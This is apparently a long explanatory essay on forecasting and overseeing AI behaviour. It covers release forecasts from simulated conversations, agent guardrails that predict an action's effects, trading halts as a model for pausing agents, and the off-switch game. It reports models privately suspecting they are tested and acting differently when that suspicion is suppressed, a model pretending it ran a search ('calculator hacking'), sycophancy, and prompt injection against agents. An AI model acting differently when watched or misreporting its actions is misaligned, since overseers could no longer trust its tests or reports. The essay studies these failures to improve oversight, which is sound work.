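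A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while doing the task, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested. They found such statements in 26.8% of transcripts from a set of scheming tests that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI had introduced in September 2025, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

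A model's written reasoning may not show all of its awareness that it is being tested. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always put into words. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, evidence from inside that model suggested that in about 29% of behavioural audits it privately considered whether it was being tested.

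Anthropic also tried to measure how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. It suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, according to a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model then cooperated modestly more with misuse and harmful instructions, while most other results changed little. The tests may therefore have understated the risk of misuse. But suspecting a test could also be part of how the model recognises malicious requests, in which case the same suspicion would help prevent misuse after release.

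### Forecasts from real conversations

Williams and colleagues try to make both assumptions more realistic by testing a new model on conversations people have already had with an older one. They keep each conversation up to a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and use automated graders to count misbehaviour. After release, they apply the same graders to real traffic to check the forecast. The detector classified 5.1% of the GPT-5.2 transcripts made this way as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones.

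They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing tests, which were built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

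The forecasts of actual rates for GPT-5.4 were less impressive. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, where a forecast is most useful. The researchers revised the method after GPT-5.4's release but finalised these forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected some errors in the baselines.

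The simulation's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

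Such differences are harder to avoid for agents, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. The team had another language model imitate the responses of tools such as code repositories. When that model had enough information about the original session, a third model could barely distinguish the imitated responses from real ones.

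This approach would have shown OpenAI how the sycophantic GPT-4o answered ordinary users, although someone would still have had to recognise flattery as a fault. It is likely to miss the rarest failures, because one that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, much as Angell and colleagues do with answers.

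Outside researchers generally can't see private conversations. When the team used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check on a chatbot, though the team did not test public data for agents.

### Delay, testers' time and withheld models

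Forecasting takes computing power and expert time. Taking 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests means generating and judging more than 3 million answers per model. Simulating more conversations widens coverage mainly through extra computing, as OpenAI points out, without requiring people to write more tests. But the GPT-4o case suggests that people are still needed to notice faults nobody has defined. OpenAI says its experts spend significant time with each model before launch, and an alpha phase adds work and possibly delay. Neither of its posts about GPT-4o gives the hours involved or says how many launches the stricter rules have blocked.

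Withholding an update usually reduces usefulness less than blocking a task does, because people can keep using the old version and lose only the improvement for as long as the delay lasts. But if the new model can do valuable work that no existing model can, they lose the whole value of that work.

In a hypothetical example, a trial phase delays every update by 14 days, 1 update in 20 has a serious fault, and the trial catches half of these faults. For every 40 updates, the trial prevents one faulty release and causes a total of 560 days of delay. The delay is worthwhile only if a faulty release does more harm than an update does good in 560 days.

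A fault may not meet that standard if the company can withdraw the model within a week, although restoring the old model does not undo decisions people made on the faulty model's advice. Giving even a few people working instructions for a biological weapon would meet it easily. A developer could therefore release minor updates quickly and reserve long trials for models whose failures it could not reverse, if it can tell in advance which models those are.

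## Web and computer agents that simulate an action before taking it

An agent in the middle of a task needs to predict what will happen if it clicks a particular button now, whereas forecasts made before a model's release cover millions of requests at once. Since about 2024, researchers have built web agents that use a world model to predict what state an action will lead to before taking it. Early systems used these predictions to pick the action most likely to finish the task. Later ones also use them to block actions that look harmful.

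### Why a web agent can't explore by trial and error

Many planning programs use tree search, which follows one branch and, if that fails, goes back to the fork and tries another. On a website, this means clicking through real pages and then backtracking. Researchers have made tree search work on private copies of websites, where they can reset the site and replay the clicks that led to an earlier page.

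Nobody can reset a live shopping site to undo what an agent has done there. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* that an agent on Amazon can submit an order, create an account or change privacy settings. The browser's back button returns to the previous page, but it doesn't cancel the order or unsend a message. An agent that explores a live site by trial and error therefore causes side effects while it is still deciding what to do.

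### WebDreamer

Gu and colleagues' system, WebDreamer, explores in imagination instead. It repeats four steps until the task is finished:

1. A language model looks at a screenshot of the page, proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, a language model describes in words how the page would change.
3. A language model scores each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0), and the system averages several such scores.
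4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page that follows, and starts again.

The researchers compared WebDreamer with an agent that does not look ahead and, on sites they could reset, with tree search. All three used GPT-4o.

| | No look-ahead | Tree search on the site | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 233 tasks on private copies of websites | 17.6% | 26.2% | 23.6% |
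| Success on 100 tasks on live websites (Online-Mind2Web) | 26% | not feasible | 37% |
| Success on 104 other live tasks (Mind2Web-Live) | 20.2% | not feasible | 25.0% |
| Actions per task, private copies | 3.4 to 5.1 | 9.9 to 13.6 | 4.1 to 5.2 |
| Seconds per task, private copies | 68 to 88 | 749 to 972 | 179 to 234 |

WebDreamer took two to three times as long as the agent without look-ahead, while tree search took about nine to twelve times as long. WebDreamer got most of the benefit of searching without interacting with the site much more than an ordinary agent does. The evidence for this is somewhat weak, because the gain on Mind2Web-Live is five tasks, which could be luck, and a second table in the paper lists the first success rate as 23.2%.

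When Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the model score the candidate actions directly, most of the improvement disappeared, which suggests that the forecasts matter. The quality of the forecaster matters too. When an open model with 7 billion parameters predicted the pages without training on web interactions, WebDreamer did slightly worse than no look-ahead on two of the three sets of tasks. After training on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, the same model came close to GPT-4o.

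WebDreamer scores actions only on progress towards the user's goal, so it is not really a safety system. If two routes both put the right item in the basket but one also signs the user up for a subscription, they can get the same score even if the forecast mentions the subscription.

### What later agents have reached

The success rates in the table are now out of date. *WebNavigator* (2026), in which agents look up routes in a stored map of each website, reports 41.3% on the full set of 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks with GPT-4o and 52.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. WebDreamer's 37% came from a sample of 100 of those tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a good map seems to help at least as much as predicting the next page. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that receive tutorials.

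Other researchers have moved the simulation into training. *DynaWeb* (2026) trains an agent inside a simulated web. On most of the websites tested, the trained agent beats one that looks ahead at run time. This avoids the delay of simulating each action before taking it, but leaves no forecast for a person or a guardrail to inspect before the agent acts.

Researchers have also used simulation to test agents. In ToolEmu (2023), by Ruan and colleagues, a language model imitates the agent's tools, so researchers can watch the agent attempt something dangerous without any real effect. The simulated replies may be unrealistic, so someone still has to judge whether a failure found this way could happen with the real tools. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) uses a similar simulation for everyday planning. The agent drafts a series of tool calls, receives simulated replies, and revises the plan until it looks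 workable before calling the real tools. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) takes a similar approach for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, partly because edits and deletions there can be irreversible.

### Forecasts that block an action

An ordinary guardrail checks whether a proposed action looks safe now. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where that isn't enough. An agent upgrades the computer's main copy of Python to get a project running. The upgrade looks harmless and fixes the immediate problem, but other software depends on the old version, and repairing the damage may mean reinstalling the whole system.

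SafePred uses a language model to predict an action's immediate effect on the screen and its longer-term effect on the task, and to check both against a written list of safety policies. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its overall plan and must propose a different action. Because the agent can still finish the task another way, this is closer to the counter-offer in Russell's Midas story than to a veto.

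Chen and colleagues tested it with a GPT-4o agent on two benchmarks. OS-Harm covers desktop tasks, and WASP covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read.

| | No guardrail | SafePred |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm: tasks that complied with the policies | 87% | 99% |
| OS-Harm: tasks completed | 22% | 35% |
| WASP: tasks that complied with the policies | 54.8% | 97.6% |
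| WASP: tasks completed | 63.1% | 97.6% |

On these figures, the guardrail removed more than 90% of violations and made the agent more useful. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions in recorded WASP runs. On OS-Harm, average latency rose from 78.5 to 232.6, about the same as with a guardrail that judged only the current action. Token use nearly doubled.

The evidence that SafePred foresees delayed harm is much weaker than these totals suggest. Chen and colleagues classified 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risk, and the unguarded agent complied on 93.2% of them, which left only three violations to prevent. SafePred prevented all three, an encouraging result that could easily fail to hold up in a larger test. They also report that the agent completed 35% of these tasks with SafePred, which can't be right because 35% of 44 isn't a whole number. Their other totals imply that the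 agent completed 11 with SafePred and 10 without it.

SafePred runs a slow language model for every check. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network that keeps a running numerical summary of the task instead of writing a description of the future. The network predicts how the summary would change after the proposed action and derives two scores from that prediction, one for immediate danger and one for danger building up over several steps. High scores stop the action or put it on hold. To limit false alarms, the researchers set the thresholds using safe runs.

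They compared it with SafePred on four collections of recorded runs. The catch and false block rates here count whole runs, not single actions.

| Test set | DreamGuard: catch rate | DreamGuard: false block rate | SafePred: catch rate | SafePred: false block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
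| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per check, while SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds. SafePred's poor results may understate how well it works, because a rival team ran it on tasks it wasn't built for. DreamGuard did much better on SafetyDrift, which supplied its training data, than on the other three sets. A run counts as caught if the guardrail raises an alarm at any point, even after the harm.

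In the simple model of a check from earlier, the drop greatly raises the loss at which DreamGuard becomes worthwhile. If a task is worth 10, 1 task in 1,000 causes harm and the cost per check is negligible, DreamGuard is worth using at its SafetyDrift rates when a harmful task loses more than about 380. At its AgentDojo rates, the loss would have to exceed about 3,800. Nearly all of that difference comes from false blocks.

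In a live test with a GPT-5.1 agent, Lin and colleagues report a safety rate of 72.9% and a utility rate of 90.4%. DreamGuard only stops actions, whereas SafePred also suggests replacements, so each false alarm from DreamGuard reduces the agent's usefulness more.

### An independent test

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the general approach on newer models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Each agent worked without forecasts, with an optional forecasting tool, or with a mandatory check that could block its actions.

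The optional forecasting tool did little to make agents' actions safer. On office-style digital tasks, agents consulted it in 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20% of the recorded consultations turned an unsafe action into a safe one. In some runs, the agent treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to carry out its plan.

The compulsory check worked better on these tasks, raising the safety scores of all four models by 3 to 10 points out of 100. Task completion hardly changed for two models and fell by about 5 and 8 points for the other two. The check used about 6.3 times as many tokens per task. On simulated household chores, it used about three times as many tokens, and the share of tasks completed safely rose from 20% to 33% for one model but fell for the other three.

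Zhao and colleagues then reversed every forecast, so that the check blocked actions it had judged safe and allowed those it had judged risky. For one model, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, while completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a high safety score alone is poor evidence that a guardrail can predict outcomes.

Another variation replaced the forecast with the result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment. This should have been close to a perfect one-step forecast, but safety was no better than with the ordinary forecasts (84.7), and completion was slightly lower. For that model at least, more accurate predictions of the next step would probably not have helped much. The remaining violations came from later decisions, or from risks that the checks on the copy did not cover.

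### An agent asked to free disk space

Suppose a user tells an agent to free 50 gigabytes on an office computer. Each action in this example is ordinary.

| Proposed action | What a simulation could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old log files | Nobody could audit past activity | A lawyer asked the company last week to keep them |
| Remove an old version of Python | Programs on this computer would stop working | A colleague's script uses it once a quarter |
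| Delete a folder that duplicates another disk | The files would still exist on the other disk | The other disk is failing |
| Clear temporary files | Some programs would start more slowly | A running calculation keeps its only results there |

The warnings in the middle column require only general knowledge and a view of the computer. A language model is trained on a lot of text about logs and Python, so it can supply them even if the user would not have thought of them. The last column depends on particular facts the simulator was never given. A larger model would not help, and neither would a test run on a copy of the computer, because the lawyer's letter is not on the computer.

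As in the diamond example, an agent that picks the action with the best forecast tends to pick one whose forecast is too optimistic. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes this problem. Here, the agent might delete the duplicate folder first because the simulator has no information about the failing disk.

The agent could easily find some of the missing facts without changing anything, by checking the health of the other disk and listing which programs have temporary files open. To learn about the lawyer's request or the colleague's script, it would have to ask someone and wait for an answer. Moving the files to another drive would make the missing facts less important, but this relies on undoing the action rather than predicting its effects.

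A prediction can also leave out information that the simulator has. The guardrail in *SafeMCP* (2026) predicts the next state before an agent acts, but it can miss a risk if that prediction is incomplete. A second check therefore examines the actual tool call just before it runs. Together, the two checks raised an agent's average safety score on one benchmark from 31.2% to 77.6%.

### How errors build up over a long plan

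Forecasting a whole plan is harder than forecasting one action, because each prediction starts from the one before. If each prediction is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance that all *n* predictions are right is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | All of 10 steps right | All of 50 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

By the same formula, small improvements in accuracy are valuable. Raising a forecaster's accuracy from 95% to 99% per step increases the number of steps it has an even chance of getting through without an error from about 13 to about 69.

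WebDreamer shows the problem after very few steps. Simulating two or three actions ahead worked less well than simulating one, though still better than simulating none. The model tended to hallucinate convenient buttons that were not on the predicted page, so every route began to look promising. The later system in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) can also revise an action before executing it, but it still simulates only one step.

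But the formula is only a rough guide. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that language models' accuracy changes over a long task and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that runs tend to either go fine or derail badly, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. A wrong forecast also doesn't necessarily ruin the task. In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026), two planners had an estimated 97.8% and 75.3% chance of making at least one error over ten steps, assuming errors at each step were independent. In a separate live test, both kinds of planner completed every task.

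The usual remedy is to check the real world again instead of relying on a long forecast, as WebDreamer does after every action. This keeps errors from accumulating and works well if the agent can correct a bad step after seeing the result, but it helps much less with irreversible effects. In the Python example, the new version installs without trouble and the damage appears later, when another program fails. The screen would show nothing wrong after the upgrade, so only a forecast several steps ahead could have prevented the damage.

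Zhao and colleagues found those forecasts the least reliable. They asked seven models to predict which later actions in recorded runs would break a rule. Several models caught a much smaller share of the risky actions beyond the first step, although overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Accuracy is misleading here because most actions are safe. If 5% of actions are risky, a forecaster that never gives a warning is still 95% accurate.

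SafePred predicts an action's long-term effects in a single description, instead of predicting a chain of screens, to limit the build-up of errors. Zhao and colleagues compared this direct method with step-by-step prediction, and neither was consistently better.

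## Trading halts and speed bumps in automated markets

Forecasts tend to fail over long chains of actions. Another strategy is to slow or pause a system so that people can see what it is doing and intervene. Financial markets have done this for decades. Their software trades much faster than people can follow, regulators require exchanges to interrupt it in some circumstances, and economists have measured some of the costs.

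### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, investigated together. Their report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, starts with a mutual fund company that began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. These contracts are futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article quoted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

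The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

Volume was a poor proxy for how much the market could absorb, because it rose even as real buyers disappeared. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them again. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

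At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause (CME Group, 2010). Prices steadied when trading resumed. CME's chairman told the Senate that the contract reopened at 1,056.75 and rose almost 4%, to 1,097, within three minutes (Duffy, 2010).

The timing suggests that the pause caused the recovery, and the regulators also concluded that it had worked. But a single crash can't prove this, and CME had an interest in crediting its own safeguard. According to FIA's *Special Report CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee*, the gap between buying and selling prices soon narrowed, but there were still far fewer orders waiting than before. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that the regulators' advisers also thought five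 seconds might be too short after major news.

The pause left the program's faulty instruction in place. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose rapidly, but this did much less damage once buyers had returned.

Other pauses contributed to a second crisis, in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after a sudden price move so that staff could check what was happening. One firm can do this safely, but when many did it at about the same time, some shares had almost no buyers left. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder offers to buy, which nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a penny.

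The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. This undid some of the worst harm, but the possibility of cancellation had made firms more cautious during the crash. A firm that bought shares and resold them could have only one of the two trades cancelled, leaving it with a position it didn't want. Regulators then set clearer rules for cancelling trades, because uncertainty about the rules can make firms less willing to trade.

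### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares, sent millions of unwanted orders over about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. These details come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. Before a new trading programme began, a technician installing the code for it missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused Power Peg's old on-switch, so orders for the new programme activated Power Peg on that server. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved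 the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. The server therefore kept sending orders after customers' orders were filled. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Knight's staff had time to prevent this. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

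After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where this one came from. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

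The staff could act but couldn't tell what was wrong, like Wiener's patient with locomotor ataxia. Slower trading would have reduced the loss while they investigated, but it would not have revealed the cause.

Knight's staff didn't need to know the cause to disconnect the router. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. The router normally carried about 1% of US share trading, so losing it for a morning would also have cost money, though almost certainly much less. The SEC found that Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight also had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. With 212 orders going in and millions coming out, even a crude automatic comparison would probably have stopped the router early.

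### How the brakes work

Exchanges halt trading after an unusual price move, for long enough that people or programs can reconsider. They also use speed bumps, which delay ordinary orders by a tiny amount of time to reduce the advantage of being fastest.

| Brake | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below its previous close | All US share trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
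| Market-wide circuit breaker, highest level | The index falls 20% | Trading stops for the day |
| Limit-up/limit-down | A share's best quote stays at the edge of its price band for more than 15 seconds | Trading in that share stops for at least 5 minutes |
| Fixed delay at IEX | Every incoming order | The order waits 350 microseconds |
| Random delay | Orders at some other venues | Each order waits a slightly different time |
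| Frequent batch auction | Every order | The order waits for the next auction, perhaps a fraction of a second away |

The market-wide breaker was introduced after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. Connault's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* reports that it stopped trading on only one day before 2020. The market fell by 7% four times in early 2020, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020). The resulting 15-minute halts added up to an hour of lost trading. The breaker's two lower levels don't apply after 3:25 p.m., according to *Wall St circuit breaker trading halts*, a guide by the broker Stake.

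The market-wide breaker did not stop trading in the 2010 crash because the index hadn't fallen far enough. Regulators therefore introduced a five-minute pause for any single share that moved 10% in five minutes, and later replaced it with limit-up/limit-down. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes how this system worked at that time. Each share had a reference price, usually its average over the last five minutes. For most of the day, a large company's shares could trade only within 5% of that price. If the reference price was $100, nobody could sell for less than $95, and trading stopped if the lowest offer stayed at $95 for more than 15 seconds. The band blocks an absurd order without interrupting anyone else, and the pause allows for the possibility that the share's value really has changed.

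Exchanges can also restrict orders before they reach the market. Gensler (2010), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing*, described price bands and caps on order size at futures exchanges.

IEX, a US stock exchange, delays orders by 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond. That is too short for a person to intervene, and if every order were delayed equally, the delay would not change which trader arrived first. It works because IEX can update the prices of certain orders already waiting to trade without the delay. When a share's price changes elsewhere, these orders move to the new price before a fast trader can trade with them at the old one.

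A random delay makes small differences in speed matter less. Suppose each order waits a random time between 0 and 2 milliseconds. A trader who is 1 microsecond faster than a rival would then arrive first 50.05% of the time instead of every time. A trader who is 1 millisecond faster would still arrive first 87.5% of the time. Traders could improve their odds by sending several copies of an order, so a venue also needs a way to discourage copies.

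Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions. All orders arriving in an interval would trade at a single price, and arriving first within the interval would bring no advantage. With 100-millisecond intervals, a firm that was 0.1 milliseconds faster than another would benefit from its lead only when news came in the last 0.1 milliseconds before an auction, or about 0.1% of the time. The average order would wait 50 milliseconds for an auction.

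Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that continuous trading rewards speed even when the speed benefits nobody else. When public news makes a quoted price out of date, the firm that posted it rushes to cancel it while many others rush to trade on it. The firm often loses this race, so it offers everyone worse prices to cover the expected losses. They found that as traders became faster, price gaps between related markets closed sooner but were no less profitable to exploit, so faster equipment had mostly changed which firm won.

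### What halts do to prices and trading

The effect of a trading halt is hard to measure because halts happen in unusually turbulent markets. Prices often remain volatile afterwards, but they might have been more volatile without the halt. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, avoided this problem by studying the Tokyo Stock Exchange, where the thresholds for a pause are fixed amounts in yen. Some shares therefore have to move only about 1.5% to cause a pause, while others have to move about 3%. This difference depends on the share's price level and has little to do with the day's news, so they could estimate the effect of the pause itself.

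One study covered the 500 largest listed companies from January 2014 to March 2021. Trading paused at the morning opening on about 9% of some 873,000 company-days. Shares that had paused were more volatile afterwards in a simple comparison, but less volatile in an estimate based on the thresholds that trigger a pause.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of a pause |
|---|---|
| Volatility in the next 30 minutes | About 31% lower |
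| Gap between the best buying and selling prices | 7.6 hundredths of a percentage point narrower |
| Value traded and number of orders waiting | No significant change after allowing for the company's size and recent trading |
| Accuracy of the price at 9:00, compared with that day's close | Lower |
| Accuracy of the price when trading began | No detectable difference |

The pauses seem to have calmed the market and helped traders, since a narrower gap between buying and selling prices makes trading cheaper. The main drawback was delay, with a median pause of three minutes. Tokyo's pauses can be short because they end as soon as new orders bring the price back within its range. Otherwise, the exchange widens the range every three minutes.

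Kasahara and Yamada could also see why the pauses worked. During them, traders placed orders against the initial move, at prices attractive enough to partly reverse it. About 14% of the move had disappeared by the time trading started. On 13 March 2020, during the COVID-19 market fall, Toyota's shares would have opened at 5,850 yen without the pause, but they opened nine minutes later at 5,926.

But the pauses helped less with volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling. This is a serious limitation for a safeguard against crashes. The estimates also mainly concern openings and shares close to the threshold, so they are weaker evidence about a collapse in the middle of the day.

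According to Kasahara and Yamada, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) reached a less favourable conclusion about Nasdaq's pauses. The 2019 study compared pauses under limit-up/limit-down with similar price moves before the rule existed. Traders worked out better prices during the pauses, but afterwards volatility rose and trading became more expensive. Kasahara and Yamada object that the market may have changed in other ways between the two periods, which is a good reason to prefer their design. But both results could be right, because Tokyo's pauses are more flexible than Nasdaq's five-minute ones.

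A halt may also cause problems before it begins. If the market is down 6% and everyone expects trading to stop at 7%, anyone who wants to sell has a reason to do so immediately, which pushes the price towards the limit. Subrahmanyam predicted this "magnet effect" in 1994. Kasahara and Yamada cite evidence for it from Cho and colleagues (2003) and from Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from SafePred's. Kasahara and Yamada's method can't rule the effect out, because everyone in Tokyo trades under the same rule and may rush for the same reason. At the opening, their study found signs of the opposite behaviour, as some traders seemed to hold back orders until the pause was about to end.

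On 24 August 2015, several trading safeguards interacted badly. By 9:35 a.m., the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 had fallen 7.8%, but the market-wide breaker, which depends on the official index, didn't stop trading because the index never showed a fall of more than 5.2%. Many shares had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, and the index still used their prices from the previous Friday. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) gives this explanation, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* includes its summary.

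Limit-up/limit-down, by contrast, triggered 1,278 trading halts that day. Of these, 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds that hold a basket of shares, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Those products averaged about three halts each, while 80% of such products had none. Traders struggled to value a fund when some of the shares inside it weren't trading. But a fund of Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though all of those shares had opened on time, so this can't be the whole explanation. Gerig and Murphy found that funds were more likely to be halted if trading in them had surged or if waiting orders had disappeared. Most of the first halts they studied came before 9:45, when the price bands were twice their normal width.

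### From trading programs to AI agents

A pause in trading works largely because other people have a financial reason to use it. If a share is selling for less than it is worth, traders can profit by buying it, which corrects the price. No one has a similar incentive to notice that an AI agent is about to delete the wrong folder, so a company that pauses its agents also has to pay someone, or run another program, to check what the agents were doing.

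An exchange can stop everyone in its market at once. An AI company can do something similar with agents on its own servers, but no single operator controls agents from several companies, or copies of an open model on private computers. Stopping only some agents can make things worse, as happened in markets in 2010 when firms separately stopped trading. Suppose one agent is copying customer records to a new database while another deletes the old ones. If an operator pauses only the first, the second may delete records that haven't been copied.

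In markets, a sudden price change is also an obvious warning sign. Agents have no equivalent for most kinds of harm, although an operator could count deletions, payments or messages and stop an agent that exceeded a limit. Knight needed this kind of rule. The count would be useless if it measured the wrong thing or arrived late, like the stale index in 2015.

An exchange can cancel a trade relatively easily, even after the price has recovered, because it has a record of both sides and the authority to reverse the trade. An AI agent's operator can restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't make a stranger forget a password that the agent has published. A short halt is therefore more valuable in a market than for an AI agent, because the exchange may still have time to cancel the bad trades made before the halt.

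Slowing down an AI agent also tends to sacrifice more useful work than slowing down a trader. A trader who beats a rival by a microsecond may gain a lot while society gains almost nothing, so a speed bump can remove that advantage with little loss to society. An agent that finishes a day's programming in an hour usually saves work, and making it ten times slower would lose most of that benefit. The argument for speed bumps applies better where agents compete with one another for something in fixed supply, such as concert tickets or appointment slots.

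One reason to copy the circuit breaker rather than the permanent delay is that it can limit harm with less lost output. If an agent performs 1,800 actions an hour and a supervisor needs 10 minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the agent can perform 300 actions in that time. A permanent tenfold slowdown would reduce that to 30, but would also cut output by 90%. A breaker that stopped the agent after 30 deletions in 10 minutes would also limit deletions to 30. If it caused one 15-minute false alarm in a 40-hour week, the agent would lose about 0.6% of its output.

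The breaker works in this example because the harm builds up over many similar actions, as it did at Knight. It would not stop a single command that erased a whole database, because it trips only after many actions.

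## A human who can veto each action: the off-switch game and the Atari experiments

A trading halt gives people time to reconsider but doesn't require anyone to approve what happens next. A stricter arrangement has a person review each action beforehand and veto it if necessary. However fast the machine is, it is supposed to act only after the person has answered. This works only if the machine does wait, and someone has to pay for the person's time.

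### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse the veto as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering one action, which is worth *U* to the human. *U* is negative if the action would do harm. The robot wants to maximise *U* but is unsure what it is. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields *U*.
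- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which yields *U*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A human who judges correctly allows the action only when *U* is positive. Waiting therefore yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 otherwise, or max(U, 0) for short. Averaged over everything the robot thinks possible, this is E[max(U, 0)]. Without the human, the robot must choose on the basis of the average alone. It acts if E[U] is positive and switches itself off if not, which yields max(E[U], 0). The gain from waiting is the difference:

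gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain can't be negative, because max(*U*, 0) is never less than either *U* or 0. It is zero only if the robot already knows whether the action is good or bad.

| | Unsure robot | Confident robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that U is +10 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Chance that U is −20 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Average result of acting at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Best result without the human | 0 (switches off) | 8.5 (acts) |
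| Average result of waiting | 6 | 9.5 |
| Gain from waiting | 6 | 1 |

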